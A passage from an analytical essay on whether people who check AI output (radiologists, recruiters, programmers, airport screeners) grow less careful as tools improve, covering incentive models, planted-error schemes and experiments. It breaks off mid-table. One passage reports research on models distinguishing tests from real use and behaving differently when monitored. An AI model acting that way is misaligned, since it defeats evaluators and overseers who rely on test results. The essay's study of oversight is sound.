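If R is her pay per correct report and p is the tool's error rate, a little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate Rp and her costs at the rate e, so she stops at e = Rp. To hold her effort at 0.5, the hospital has to pay 5 per correct report if the tool errs 10% of the time, 50 if it errs 1%, and 500 if it errs 0.1%. The hospital spends nearly all of this money on reports that would have been correct without her.

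Yin and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 extends this to any payment that rises in a straight line with the number of correct answers, provided the worker doesn't mind risk. Keeping effort above a fixed level requires an expected payment of at least C/p, where C depends on that level. Paying only for a random sample of audited reports doesn't help, because the tool got most of those right too.

Their Theorem 3.2 covers more complicated rules, such as bonuses for reaching a target or for agreeing with other reviewers. The payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but the guaranteed growth is much slower. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the payment must be at least C × log(1/p), and this minimum only triples as p falls from 10% to 0.1%. The payment has to grow because a careful worker and a careless one can differ in accuracy by at most p. When the tool is right 90% of the time, the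 rule has to distinguish them between 90% and 100% accuracy, and when it is right 99% of the time, between 99% and 100%. A rule that works for every tool therefore has to add at least a fixed amount of pay for each tenfold drop in p.

The proof depends on requiring one rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can, in theory, do better. Suppose the tool errs on 0.1% of scans and the hospital pays 824 for every batch of 1,000 reports without a single error. In the example above, the radiologist again chooses an effort of 0.5, but the expected cost is about 0.5 per report instead of 500. But the hospital would have to find out the truth about all 1,000 scans, and much of her pay would depend on luck. She would earn the bonus 61% of the time with that effort and 37% of the time if she checked nothing. The hospital would also need larger batches as the tool improved.

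The model also excludes fines, because payments cannot be negative. A penalty of 500 for each wrong report would give the radiologist the same reason to check as a reward of 500 for each correct one. At an error rate of 0.1% and an effort of 0.5, the penalty would cost her only 0.25 per report on average. Fear of a lawsuit works the same way, so it can keep an overseer careful without extra pay. But if the tool makes a tenth as many errors, a penalty of the same size sustains only a tenth of the effort, as would a reward.

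### Adding a sense of duty

Wharton's summary also states that professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Yin and colleagues' model cannot support that claim because the worker in it cares only about money and effort. The extension below gives the worker one of two further motives. It is not part of their work, and its numbers are invented.

One is a duty to look. Suppose the radiologist feels that she owes every patient a proper reading, whatever it turns up, and that this is worth m to her per unit of effort. Her effort becomes

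e = Rp + m

The other is concern for results. Suppose she minds each wrong report as much as she would mind losing w. Effort then matters to her only when the tool has erred, so

e = (R + w) × p

The table sets R at 2, m at 0.4 and w at 4.

| AI error rate | Effort from pay alone | Pay and a duty to look | Pay and concern for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
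| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.006 |

With the least accurate tool, both radiologists check equally hard. With the most accurate one, the radiologist who feels a duty to look still checks two-thirds as much as before, while the one who cares only about results has almost stopped. Concern for results weakens along with the incentive from pay because both depend on there being errors to catch. An organisation with an excellent AI therefore relies most on a norm of always looking. Without that norm, checking would fall by two-thirds in the top row of the table and by more than 99% in the bottom row.

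The number of errors at stake, however, falls as the tool becomes more accurate. If the duty vanished, 40 more errors per 1,000 scans would get through with the least accurate tool, and 0.4 with the most accurate. Whether the duty is worth maintaining depends on how much harm an error does. If a missed bleed does harm worth H in the same units, the total of harm and effort is lowest when effort equals H × p, up to a maximum of 1. At an error rate (p) of 0.1%, a harm of 100 would justify an effort of only 0.1, so a radiologist who put in 0.4 would be spending time that other patients could use. A harm of 1,000 would justify full effort.

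The extension also shows why we can learn little about motives from a fall in checking. Suppose a radiologist's effort is 0.06 with a tool that errs 1% of the time. She may care about results as much as she always has. Or her sense of duty may have shrunk from 0.4 to 0.04, which gives the same total (0.02 + 0.04). If the hospital told her that the tool errs on 10% of scans from a new scanner, her effort would return to 0.60 in the first case but reach only 0.24 in the second.

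A hospital could measure this by giving its radiologists several sets of AI-read scans and truthfully telling them the AI's error rate for each set. If a radiologist's checking effort is 0.60 at an error rate of 10% and 0.42 at 1%, a straight line through the two points gives 0.40 at an error rate of zero. That 0.40 is the part of her effort that doesn't depend on expecting to find errors. If it shrank over a year of working with the tool while her response to higher error rates stayed the same, a weaker sense of duty to check would explain the change better than reasonable reliance on the tool. Real effort probably won't follow a straight line exactly, and attention can fail for reasons unrelated to motive.

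### Rare targets are easy to miss

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In an artificial baggage-screening task that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Players of a baggage-search game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

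An AI tool can make the problems a person is checking for rare in the cases it leaves unmarked, even if they used to be common. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the tool marks 95 of them without any false alarms. Before the tool, a radiologist would find a bleed in one scan out of ten. Among the 905 unmarked scans, she would find one in about 180. If the tool marked 99 of the 100, there would be only one bleed in 901 unmarked scans.

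The effect also occurs among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases showed cancer. Readers missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary clinical work than in that session.

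People would show this pattern if they decided to make less effort, but it could also have other causes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some laboratory tasks, people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it too soon. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) suggest mind wandering as another cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people look for a coloured T among Ls in 1,420 displays each. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect.

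The participants in that experiment earned a flat £12 and got no feedback on their accuracy, so a calculation about pay probably doesn't explain the difference. Mind wandering is usually not a choice, and nobody had taught the participants a norm about finding Ts. Motive can still play a part, because someone who cares less about a task may let her thoughts drift sooner. The researchers relied on participants' own reports of mind wandering and could not assign it at random.

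People whose minds were wandering took longer to report that the target was absent. If a hospital logs reading times, a longer time may therefore mean that the scan got less attention.

Incentives somewhat influence the prevalence effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a higher reward than common ones, although a target's frequency influenced them more than its reward did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that drivers are also less likely to notice hazards that have become rare. If attention lapses even when people want to find the target, a strong sense of duty would protect patients less than the extension to Yin and colleagues' model implies, because that model assumes that a given effort always produces the same catch rate.

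### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports the best-known experiment on AI quality and human effort. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that tested numeracy, so each had a correct answer. Recruiters worked with no AI, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was almost always right. They knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

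The theory behind the experiment explains the drop in checking without appealing to social norms. Investigating an applicant takes effort, so a recruiter does it only if the AI's signal leaves her unsure. A more precise AI leaves her unsure less often, so she investigates less. As precision increases, the final decisions can therefore get worse, until the AI is nearly perfect.

| | No AI | Bad AI (75%) | Good AI (85%) |
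|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |

Recruiters with the good AI followed it more often than recruiters with the bad AI and spent far less time on each application. The difference in correct decisions between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment is known for showing that a better AI produces worse decisions because of another measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On that measure, recruiters with the bad AI did better, at the edge of statistical significance.

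The time recruiters spent on each application also fits the idea of falling asleep less well than the title suggests. Recruiters with the good AI took about as long as those with no AI, while those with the bad AI took about 50% longer. If effort depended only on how much a recruiter's own judgement mattered, those with no AI should have worked hardest. Perhaps recruiters took longer with the bad AI because its mistakes gave them something to look for.

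Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the good AI alone would have been right 85% of the time. The recruiters who used it were right about ten points less often, so they would have done better by checking less. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed only slightly (such as "very well" against "well"). Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more confident that the differences in time and effort would.

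Radiologists can also rely on an AI too little. Alex Moehring and colleagues studied hundreds of them and found that those with access to an AI diagnostic tool did about as well on average as those without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. According to Wharton, they considered the tool's predictions but gave them too little weight compared with their own judgement. An accurate AI therefore does not automatically make professionals passive, and when they give it too little weight, checking it less might even improve their decisions.

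### Programmers and silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me*, a study of people overseeing AI agents, followed its interviews with an experiment. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained a "silent" defect that passed them. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

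The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, so these people can't have missed defects because it was almost always right. They may still have expected it to be right because of their experience with better agents. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the compulsory checks, for instance by running an example of their own. That produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases, and they misread it in five of those. Skill also made a difference, with beginners fixing 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people.

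People's ability to check an AI's work can also affect how much they choose to check it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model a rational worker who decides what to delegate to an AI and how carefully to verify the result. They find that tiny differences in workers' ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. In a hospital, one radiologist might check everything while an almost equally skilled colleague checks almost nothing, and a manager could wrongly conclude that the second is less conscientious.

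Vigilance may also have faded quickly in the experiment. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A reasoned estimate of the agent's reliability should not change that fast. Someone who began with no idea of the error rate might put it at two-thirds after one failure and at a half after a failure and a success. In the simple version of Yin and colleagues' model, that change would reduce effort by a quarter. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and across the whole experiment participants were no better at finding silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

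### Reasonable inattention or lost duty

None of these studies measured people's sense of duty before and after they worked with an AI, so they cannot show whether that sense weakened. They do show that checking can become less effective even where a lost norm is an unlikely cause, as when people looked for Ts on a screen and had no professional norm to lose.

The mammography study is the most relevant to the CT team because its readers were professionals in a field with a strong tradition of careful reading. They found more of the cancers in the special session, when cancer was common, which is hard to explain if they had stopped caring. The session may also have made them more careful for other reasons, such as knowing that researchers would score it. Even so, whatever norms the screening service had did not prevent the misses in everyday work. For rare findings, some of the vigilance that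 a hospital might fear losing to AI probably never existed.

Two pieces of evidence bear more directly on whether people feel a duty to check. Dell'Acqua asked the recruiters afterwards whether they had felt personally responsible for their decisions. Their answers might have shown whether a better AI weakens that feeling, but Dell'Acqua does not report them. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one student said that accepting the agent's work unread was "not good" and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. This student still accepted the norm of checking but had stopped following it, and better information about the AI's error rate would not obviously change that.

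## How better scores can hide weaker checking, and when that matters

The argument's fourth premise is that an organisation's metrics would not show that its overseers have become less careful. Whatever the reason they check less, the share of reports that are wrong is p × (1 − q), where p is the AI's error rate and q is the share of its errors that overseers catch.

Suppose the hospital's first tool errs on 10% of scans and its radiologists catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of reports are wrong. The hospital then buys a tool that errs on only 1% of scans, and the catch rate falls to 10%. Only 0.9% of reports are now wrong, even though the radiologists miss most of the tool's errors. A year later the hospital replaces its scanner, and the tool errs on 10% of the unfamiliar images. Because the radiologists still catch only 10% of errors, 9% of reports are wrong, compared with the 2% that would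 be wrong if they still caught 80%.

| Per 1,000 scans | Old tool, careful checking | New tool, careful checking | New tool, weak checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors the radiologists catch | 80 | 8 | 1 |
| Errors that reach patients | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| Errors that reach patients if the tool errs on 10% of scans | 20 | 20 | 90 |

A manager who compares this year with last year sees that errors fell from 20 to 9. She doesn't see that they could have fallen to 2, because she has no such department to compare with. She also can't work out the catch rate from the final figure, since 9 errors would also remain if the tool made 45 and radiologists caught 80% of them. She would need to know how often the tool was wrong before anyone corrected it. The hospital may not even know about all 9 errors, because it may learn of a missed bleed only if the patient comes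 back.

### How far the catch rate falls

The drop from 80% to 10% is invented, but two experiments suggest that readers do catch less when an AI misleads them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes both. In one, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If the CT team's catch rate fell from 71% to 39% in the same way, a return to a 10% error rate would leave 61 wrong reports per 1,000 instead of 29.

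In the other experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build the readers' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. Both experiments contained far more AI errors than readers would see at work, so Sánchez takes them as evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead readers, not as estimates of how much readers miss in practice.

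Training may not solve this. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

### When less checking is a saving

The hospital's director could reply that the radiologists' checks were only meant to prevent errors, which have fallen from 20 to 9. If the department can achieve that with less reading, its most expensive staff have more time for patients who need them. On this view, the lower catch rate is no more a loss than the decline in accountants' mental arithmetic after they bought calculators.

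Breast screening provides good evidence for this reply. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the usual reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which would have risen if readers were missing more, was no higher with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

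Some screening for diabetic eye disease needs no specialist. In a trial with 900 people, an autonomous system detected 87% of those with the disease and cleared 91% of those without it, and no specialist reread the images at the point of care.

The Swedish result is compatible with the experiment on British readers, because readers may catch fewer of the cancers an AI misses while the AI finds more than enough others to compensate. But the Swedish trial tested one AI system in one national programme, so it can't show what would happen if the system's error rate suddenly rose.

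The director's argument can still hold even with a sudden rise. Suppose the old tool errs on 10% of all scans, and the new one errs on 1% of familiar scans and 10% of unfamiliar ones. Even with weak checking, the new tool lets fewer errors through unless more than about 14% of scans are unfamiliar. The argument is convincing where errors are independent of one another, small and easy to reverse. If an AI that processes travel expenses occasionally rejects a valid claim, the employee complains and the office pays, so an accountant doesn't need to study every receipt.

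### Severe, shared and hidden errors

The director counts all errors equally. If 1% of scans are unfamiliar, the old tool with careful checking is the safer choice only if an error on an unfamiliar scan does about 16 times as much harm as an ordinary one. A slightly wrong measurement of a harmless cyst wouldn't do that much harm, but missing an unusual bleed that kills the patient could. A hospital that reports only its total errors would not know which kind it had.

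Counting failures also misleads when many organisations depend on the same model. Imagine 100 hospitals with 100 different tools, each with a 1% chance in any month of failing on some new type of scan. On average, one hospital a month has a failure. Its figures look odd beside those of the other 99, which can lend it radiologists. If all 100 hospitals share one such tool, most months have no failures, but about once every eight years the tool fails everywhere at once. The average number of failures is the same, but when the shared tool fails, no hospital looks unusual and none has radiologists to spare. Careful radiologists would help, because they don't all overlook the same things, but years of using the same reliable tool may have made them all less careful.

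Even attentive staff may not notice when a model performs poorly. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so can't judge how a model performs across a population. To judge that, someone had to collect the results from many patients, as Bolsin did with the deaths at Bristol.

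The director's argument also assumes that the hospital knows the tool's error rate. Developers normally estimate it by testing, which works only if the tool behaves the same way in use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes "evaluation awareness", the ability of some AI models to distinguish tests from real use and adapt their behaviour. If a system errs on 1% of tasks in tests and 5% in use, and its overseers catch 10% of the errors, then 4.5% of its results are still wrong after checking, compared with the 0.9% expected from the tests.

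The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

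These findings concern general-purpose models that act as agents, often monitored by another AI. A tool that only marks bleeds on a scan is unlikely to distinguish a test from real use. But for the systems in AISI's tests, a good score is weaker evidence that people can safely check less.

### Why a nominal check is no precaution

Zanardelli (2025) argues in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* that keeping a person in the process, as a hospital worried about such failures might do, is not automatically a safe choice. Zanardelli simulated 86.4 million tasks that an organisation gave to people, machines or both. Using both usually earned the smallest margin, because the organisation had to pay for both, and poor work could bring a further penalty.

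On difficult tasks, combining people and machines was the most profitable choice if together they did better than the average of their separate performances. This remained true where errors were expensive, even when the machines were better than the people. If the combination only matched that average, it did worse than either alone and could lose money. Its results also varied less within each scenario, which Zanardelli suggests may be why it feels safe.

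The data are synthetic, and the bad outcome partly follows from the assumptions, since an average can't beat the better of two performers. A radiologist who only corrected errors would never make the tool's output worse, but real overseers also change correct reports by mistake. With the new tool, a careful radiologist removes 8 errors per 1,000 scans and an inattentive one removes 1. If the inattentive one also introduces errors into two correct reports, patients would be better off without her check, which the hospital is also paying for.

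Real physicians don't always benefit much from working with an AI either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to a model that outscored them helped so little.

### Whether careful checking comes back

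The harm from a hidden decline in checking depends on how quickly the decline reverses. Suppose the CT team reads 1,000 scans a week when the new scanner arrives. If a warning restores the old catch rate at once, almost no extra errors reach patients. If the rate climbs by ten points a week from 10% to 80%, 280 more errors reach patients than with the old tool and careful checking. In an ordinary week, 11 fewer errors reach patients with the new tool, so making up for the 280 takes about 25 ordinary weeks. If the catch rate stays at 10%, 70 extra errors reach patients every week.

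Recovery requires both skill and motive, and researchers know more about skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out adenomas but still performed some colonoscopies without it. They compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed by the same 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

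Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, called the colonoscopy study the first with real-world data that might indicate a loss of skill from using AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have affected the result. The study did not assign colonoscopies at random, and the two periods may have differed in season or in the patients who had an unassisted examination.

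The Polish researchers, quoted in The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, said the drop occurred in several centres and among most of the doctors. They were surprised that it was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance could also produce that pattern, because a centre's detection rate will tend to fall after an unusually good three months.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors across 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

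| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, because those doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work. This is encouraging but uncertain, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The AI also had not improved the experienced doctors' detection, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

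Overseers also need practice to keep their skills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that better AI can weaken oversight because it takes over the work that kept overseers competent. The paper recommends that overseers regularly work without the system, as pilots do when they fly without autopilot.

Neither colonoscopy study measured motivation. The Polish doctors may have become worse at spotting adenomas, or they may have searched less hard after getting used to AI help. Their detection rate in ordinary work can't distinguish these explanations, though an announced exam could have. Researchers have hardly measured whether overseers lose motivation in a lasting way, but two results suggest they could. Late pick-ups at Haifa daycares stayed high after the fine ended, and in a threshold model, a norm can fail to recover even after the cause of its collapse is gone.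 Neither result involves people who check an AI. Staff turnover could make recovery harder, because a radiologist who joined after the AI tool arrived has no earlier habit of reading scans in full to return to.

### Signs that checking has weakened

The most direct indicator is the catch rate on known errors, which a hospital can measure with sentinel tasks. Its main weakness is the prevalence effect, which means that if the hospital plants many bleeds, the catch rate will overstate how well the radiologists do on an ordinary day. But if it plants few, the measured rate will depend heavily on chance. With 20 planted bleeds a year and a true catch rate of 50%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere between 30% and 70%. Planted errors also tend to resemble mistakes the hospital already knows about, so a high catch rate is weak evidence that radiologists would catch unfamiliar ones.

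Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians perform without AI. Because clinicians would know they were being tested, these audits would reveal a loss of skill but not a loss of motivation. Nobody yet knows how often to run them or how small a decline they could detect.

Time spent on each scan is hard to interpret, although it is easy to record. In the Norwegian trial, both groups of doctors took longer to inspect the bowel while the AI was on, but the experienced doctors did not find more polyps. A shorter time may mean that the reading was careless, or that the tool helped a careful reader rule something out quickly.

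Hospitals could also record how often radiologists override the tool and what share of those overrides are right. A low override rate is ambiguous, and Sánchez cautions that a high one may only mean clinicians are tired of the tool's alerts. The share that are right can be even more misleading. Suppose a careful radiologist wrongly changes 4 correct reports per 1,000 scans. With the old tool, she also makes 80 correct overrides, so 95% of her overrides are right. With the new tool, she makes only 8 correct overrides and the share falls to 67%, although she is as careful as before. An inattentive colleague who corrects one obvious error and changes nothing else would have a share of 100%.

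A near-miss report records an error that somebody caught before it did harm. In the example, near misses fall from 80 to 1 per 1,000 scans. The better tool accounts for most of that fall, from 80 to 8, and weaker checking accounts for the rest. Reports also depend on people's willingness to write them, which may decline along with the habit of careful reading. If reports become rare while the catch rate on sentinel tasks holds steady, the hospital should first find out whether its staff have stopped reporting.

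## Whether checking can be rewarded without weakening the sense of duty

A hospital whose radiologists have stopped checking carefully could pay them to start again. Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research recommends rewarding oversight explicitly instead of relying on professional norms. Cases like the Haifa day-care fine raise the worry that payment could weaken the sense of duty. A radiologist who reads unmarked scans because she owes it to the patient might come to see reading them as a paid service she can decline on a busy day. The argument's fifth premise is that pay cannot make up for losing that sense of duty.

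These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bastani and Cachon are concerned with how much checking an employer gets, while the worry is about why people check. Both could be right, since a bonus can partly crowd out duty and still leave more checking than before. A bonus would be a bad choice, though, if it reduced the effort people made out of duty by more than the effort it added, or if duty had led people to check for errors that the bonus doesn't cover.

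### Planting errors and paying for each one caught

Yin and colleagues avoid the rising cost of paying for correct reports by adding errors that the employer controls. In the CT department, their scheme would work like this:

1. For each scan, software decides at random, with probability ρ, whether to make it a sentinel task.
2. On a sentinel task, the radiologist sees a wrong output, such as an unmarked bleed. On every other scan, the tool works normally.
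3. She decides how closely to look without knowing which kind of scan she has.
4. If she corrects a planted error, the hospital pays her a bonus of b.

With the same simple catch rate and cost of effort as before (e and e²/2), her expected bonus minus that cost is

ρ × b × e − e²/2

This is largest at e = ρb, so the AI's own error rate does not affect her effort. If the hospital plants errors in 5% of scans and pays 10 for each one caught, her effort is 0.5 whether the tool errs on one scan in ten or one in a thousand. She catches half of the planted errors, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per scan. With the more accurate tool, the hospital would have to pay about 500 per correct report to get the same effort.

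Theorem 4.1 gives the general condition:

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here, μ(b) is how much she values the bonus, q′(e) is how much a little more effort improves her catch rate, and c′(e) is how much of a burden that extra effort is to her. The hospital can plant fewer errors and pay more for each. In the simple case, planting errors in 1% of scans and paying 50 produces the same effort at the same expected cost. But her income then depends more on luck, so if she dislikes risk, the bonus would have to be even larger.

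Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations of data labelling. It cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70% to 80% compared with other methods. The simulated labellers responded to money as the theory assumes, so the results can't show how real people would respond.

### When the bonus costs some duty

The worker in this model has no sense of duty to lose. The next step, which is not part of Yin and colleagues' work, brings back the duty to look. Suppose that duty led the radiologist to make an effort of m before the scheme, and the bonus reduces it by d. Her effort becomes

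e = ρb + m − d

Here ρb is the price effect, so the scheme increases checking only if ρb is greater than d. The table uses invented numbers, with m at 0.4 as before and planted errors in 5% of scans. The last column assumes that lost duty does not recover.

| | Effort during the scheme | Effort after it ends |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bonus of 2, small loss of duty (d = 0.05) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
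| Bonus of 2, large loss of duty (d = 0.30) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bonus of 10, small loss of duty (d = 0.05) | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Bonus of 10, large loss of duty (d = 0.30) | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Unless a bonus makes a radiologist actively resentful, it can at most eliminate the sense of duty she already had, so a scheme with ρb above 0.4 cannot reduce her checking while it lasts. A small bonus is riskier. Israeli students collected less for charity when they were promised 1%. But a large bonus can leave the hospital dependent on it. In the bottom row, the manager sees effort rise from 0.40 to 0.60 and has no reason to suspect that the radiologist's sense of duty has weakened until someone cuts the bonus to save money.

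The loss could also appear sooner, in work the bonus doesn't cover. If the hospital pays only for bleeds, the radiologist's effort looking for skull fractures could fall from 0.40 to 0.10 in the same row, even if the bonus diverted none of her attention. The hospital could estimate d by planting fractures as well, without paying for them, and giving the bonus for bleeds to a random half of its departments. If the paid departments caught fewer fractures than the others, either attention had moved to bleeds or duty had weakened. Withdrawing the bonus would help distinguish the two, because attention should return to fractures even if duty might not recover.

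The experiments on charity, games and blood donation suggest that incentives usually add at least as much effort as they crowd out, but we can't infer much from them about the size of d for people who check an AI. The fifth premise is too strong for errors of a known kind, since the hospital can plant those and pay people enough to look for them. It is more convincing for errors that nobody has thought of, because the hospital can't plant them and so still depends on people looking for errors they aren't paid to find.

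### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long used planted errors. Their X-ray machines use *threat image projection*, which occasionally adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When a security officer presses a button to report a threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was projected. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the added picture. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces the principle to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

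The practice resembles Yin and colleagues' scheme most closely where money is involved. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores, and that the EU requires extra training for those who score too low. They analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering 1.2 million projected threats and 728 officers. The machines added a threat to 2.9% of bags.

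Officers who caught more projected threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Officers with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing, equivalent to about an 85% chance of catching the smuggler instead of the average 79%. Performance on planted errors therefore reflects real detection ability, although officers caught a larger share of projected threats than of smuggled items.

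The scores are less suitable for rewarding or punishing individuals. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences, which means at least 80% of the variation in scores comes from true differences between people. To reach that level, officers had to see between 159 and 324 projected threats each in each half-year, and in the last half-year 82% of them had seen too few. A radiologist who reads 200 unmarked scans a week would meet about 260 planted errors in half a year at a rate of 5%, but only about 52 at a rate of 1%. Planting fewer errors and paying more for each would make her score a poor basis for sending her on a course or ending her contract.

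People may also learn to recognise planted errors. The average hit rate at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether officers had improved or had become familiar with the images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested another possibility, that officers notice when a projected threat looks artificial. In their study, 83 officers searched images based on 600 real projections, about one in six of which had a visible flaw. A bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe was no easier to find, but a threat at an odd angle to the objects around it was. Without such misaligned threats, officers at the airport would have missed an estimated 12.8% of projections instead of 11.7%. Leaving out the simplest bags made a larger difference, with a detection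 rate about ten points lower.

Yin and colleagues' model allows for a radiologist recognizing some of the planted errors. Her effort on an ordinary scan depends on how likely she thinks it is to contain one. If she puts the probability at 4% when the hospital plants errors in 5% of scans, her effort on ordinary scans falls from 0.5 to 0.4. It falls to zero only if she can always tell the two kinds of scan apart before she looks closely. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes, which look natural because they are real mistakes, but a hospital with an excellent tool would have few of these.

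Whether feedback from planted threats strengthens officers' motivation may depend on whether they take it as information or as control. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* lists "enhanced motivation and vigilance" among the benefits, but QinetiQ supplies the system to British airports. The records that Buser and colleagues analysed contain only hits and misses, so they don't measure motivation. Buser and colleagues also warn that an officer who meets threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the machine reports that it has not added a threat image. Airports therefore still need covert tests with real objects.

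### Rewarding independent thought

An employer could instead pay people for reaching an answer without the AI. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026), 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or solved the picture themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 3 more if they had solved the picture themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the picture themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

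| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
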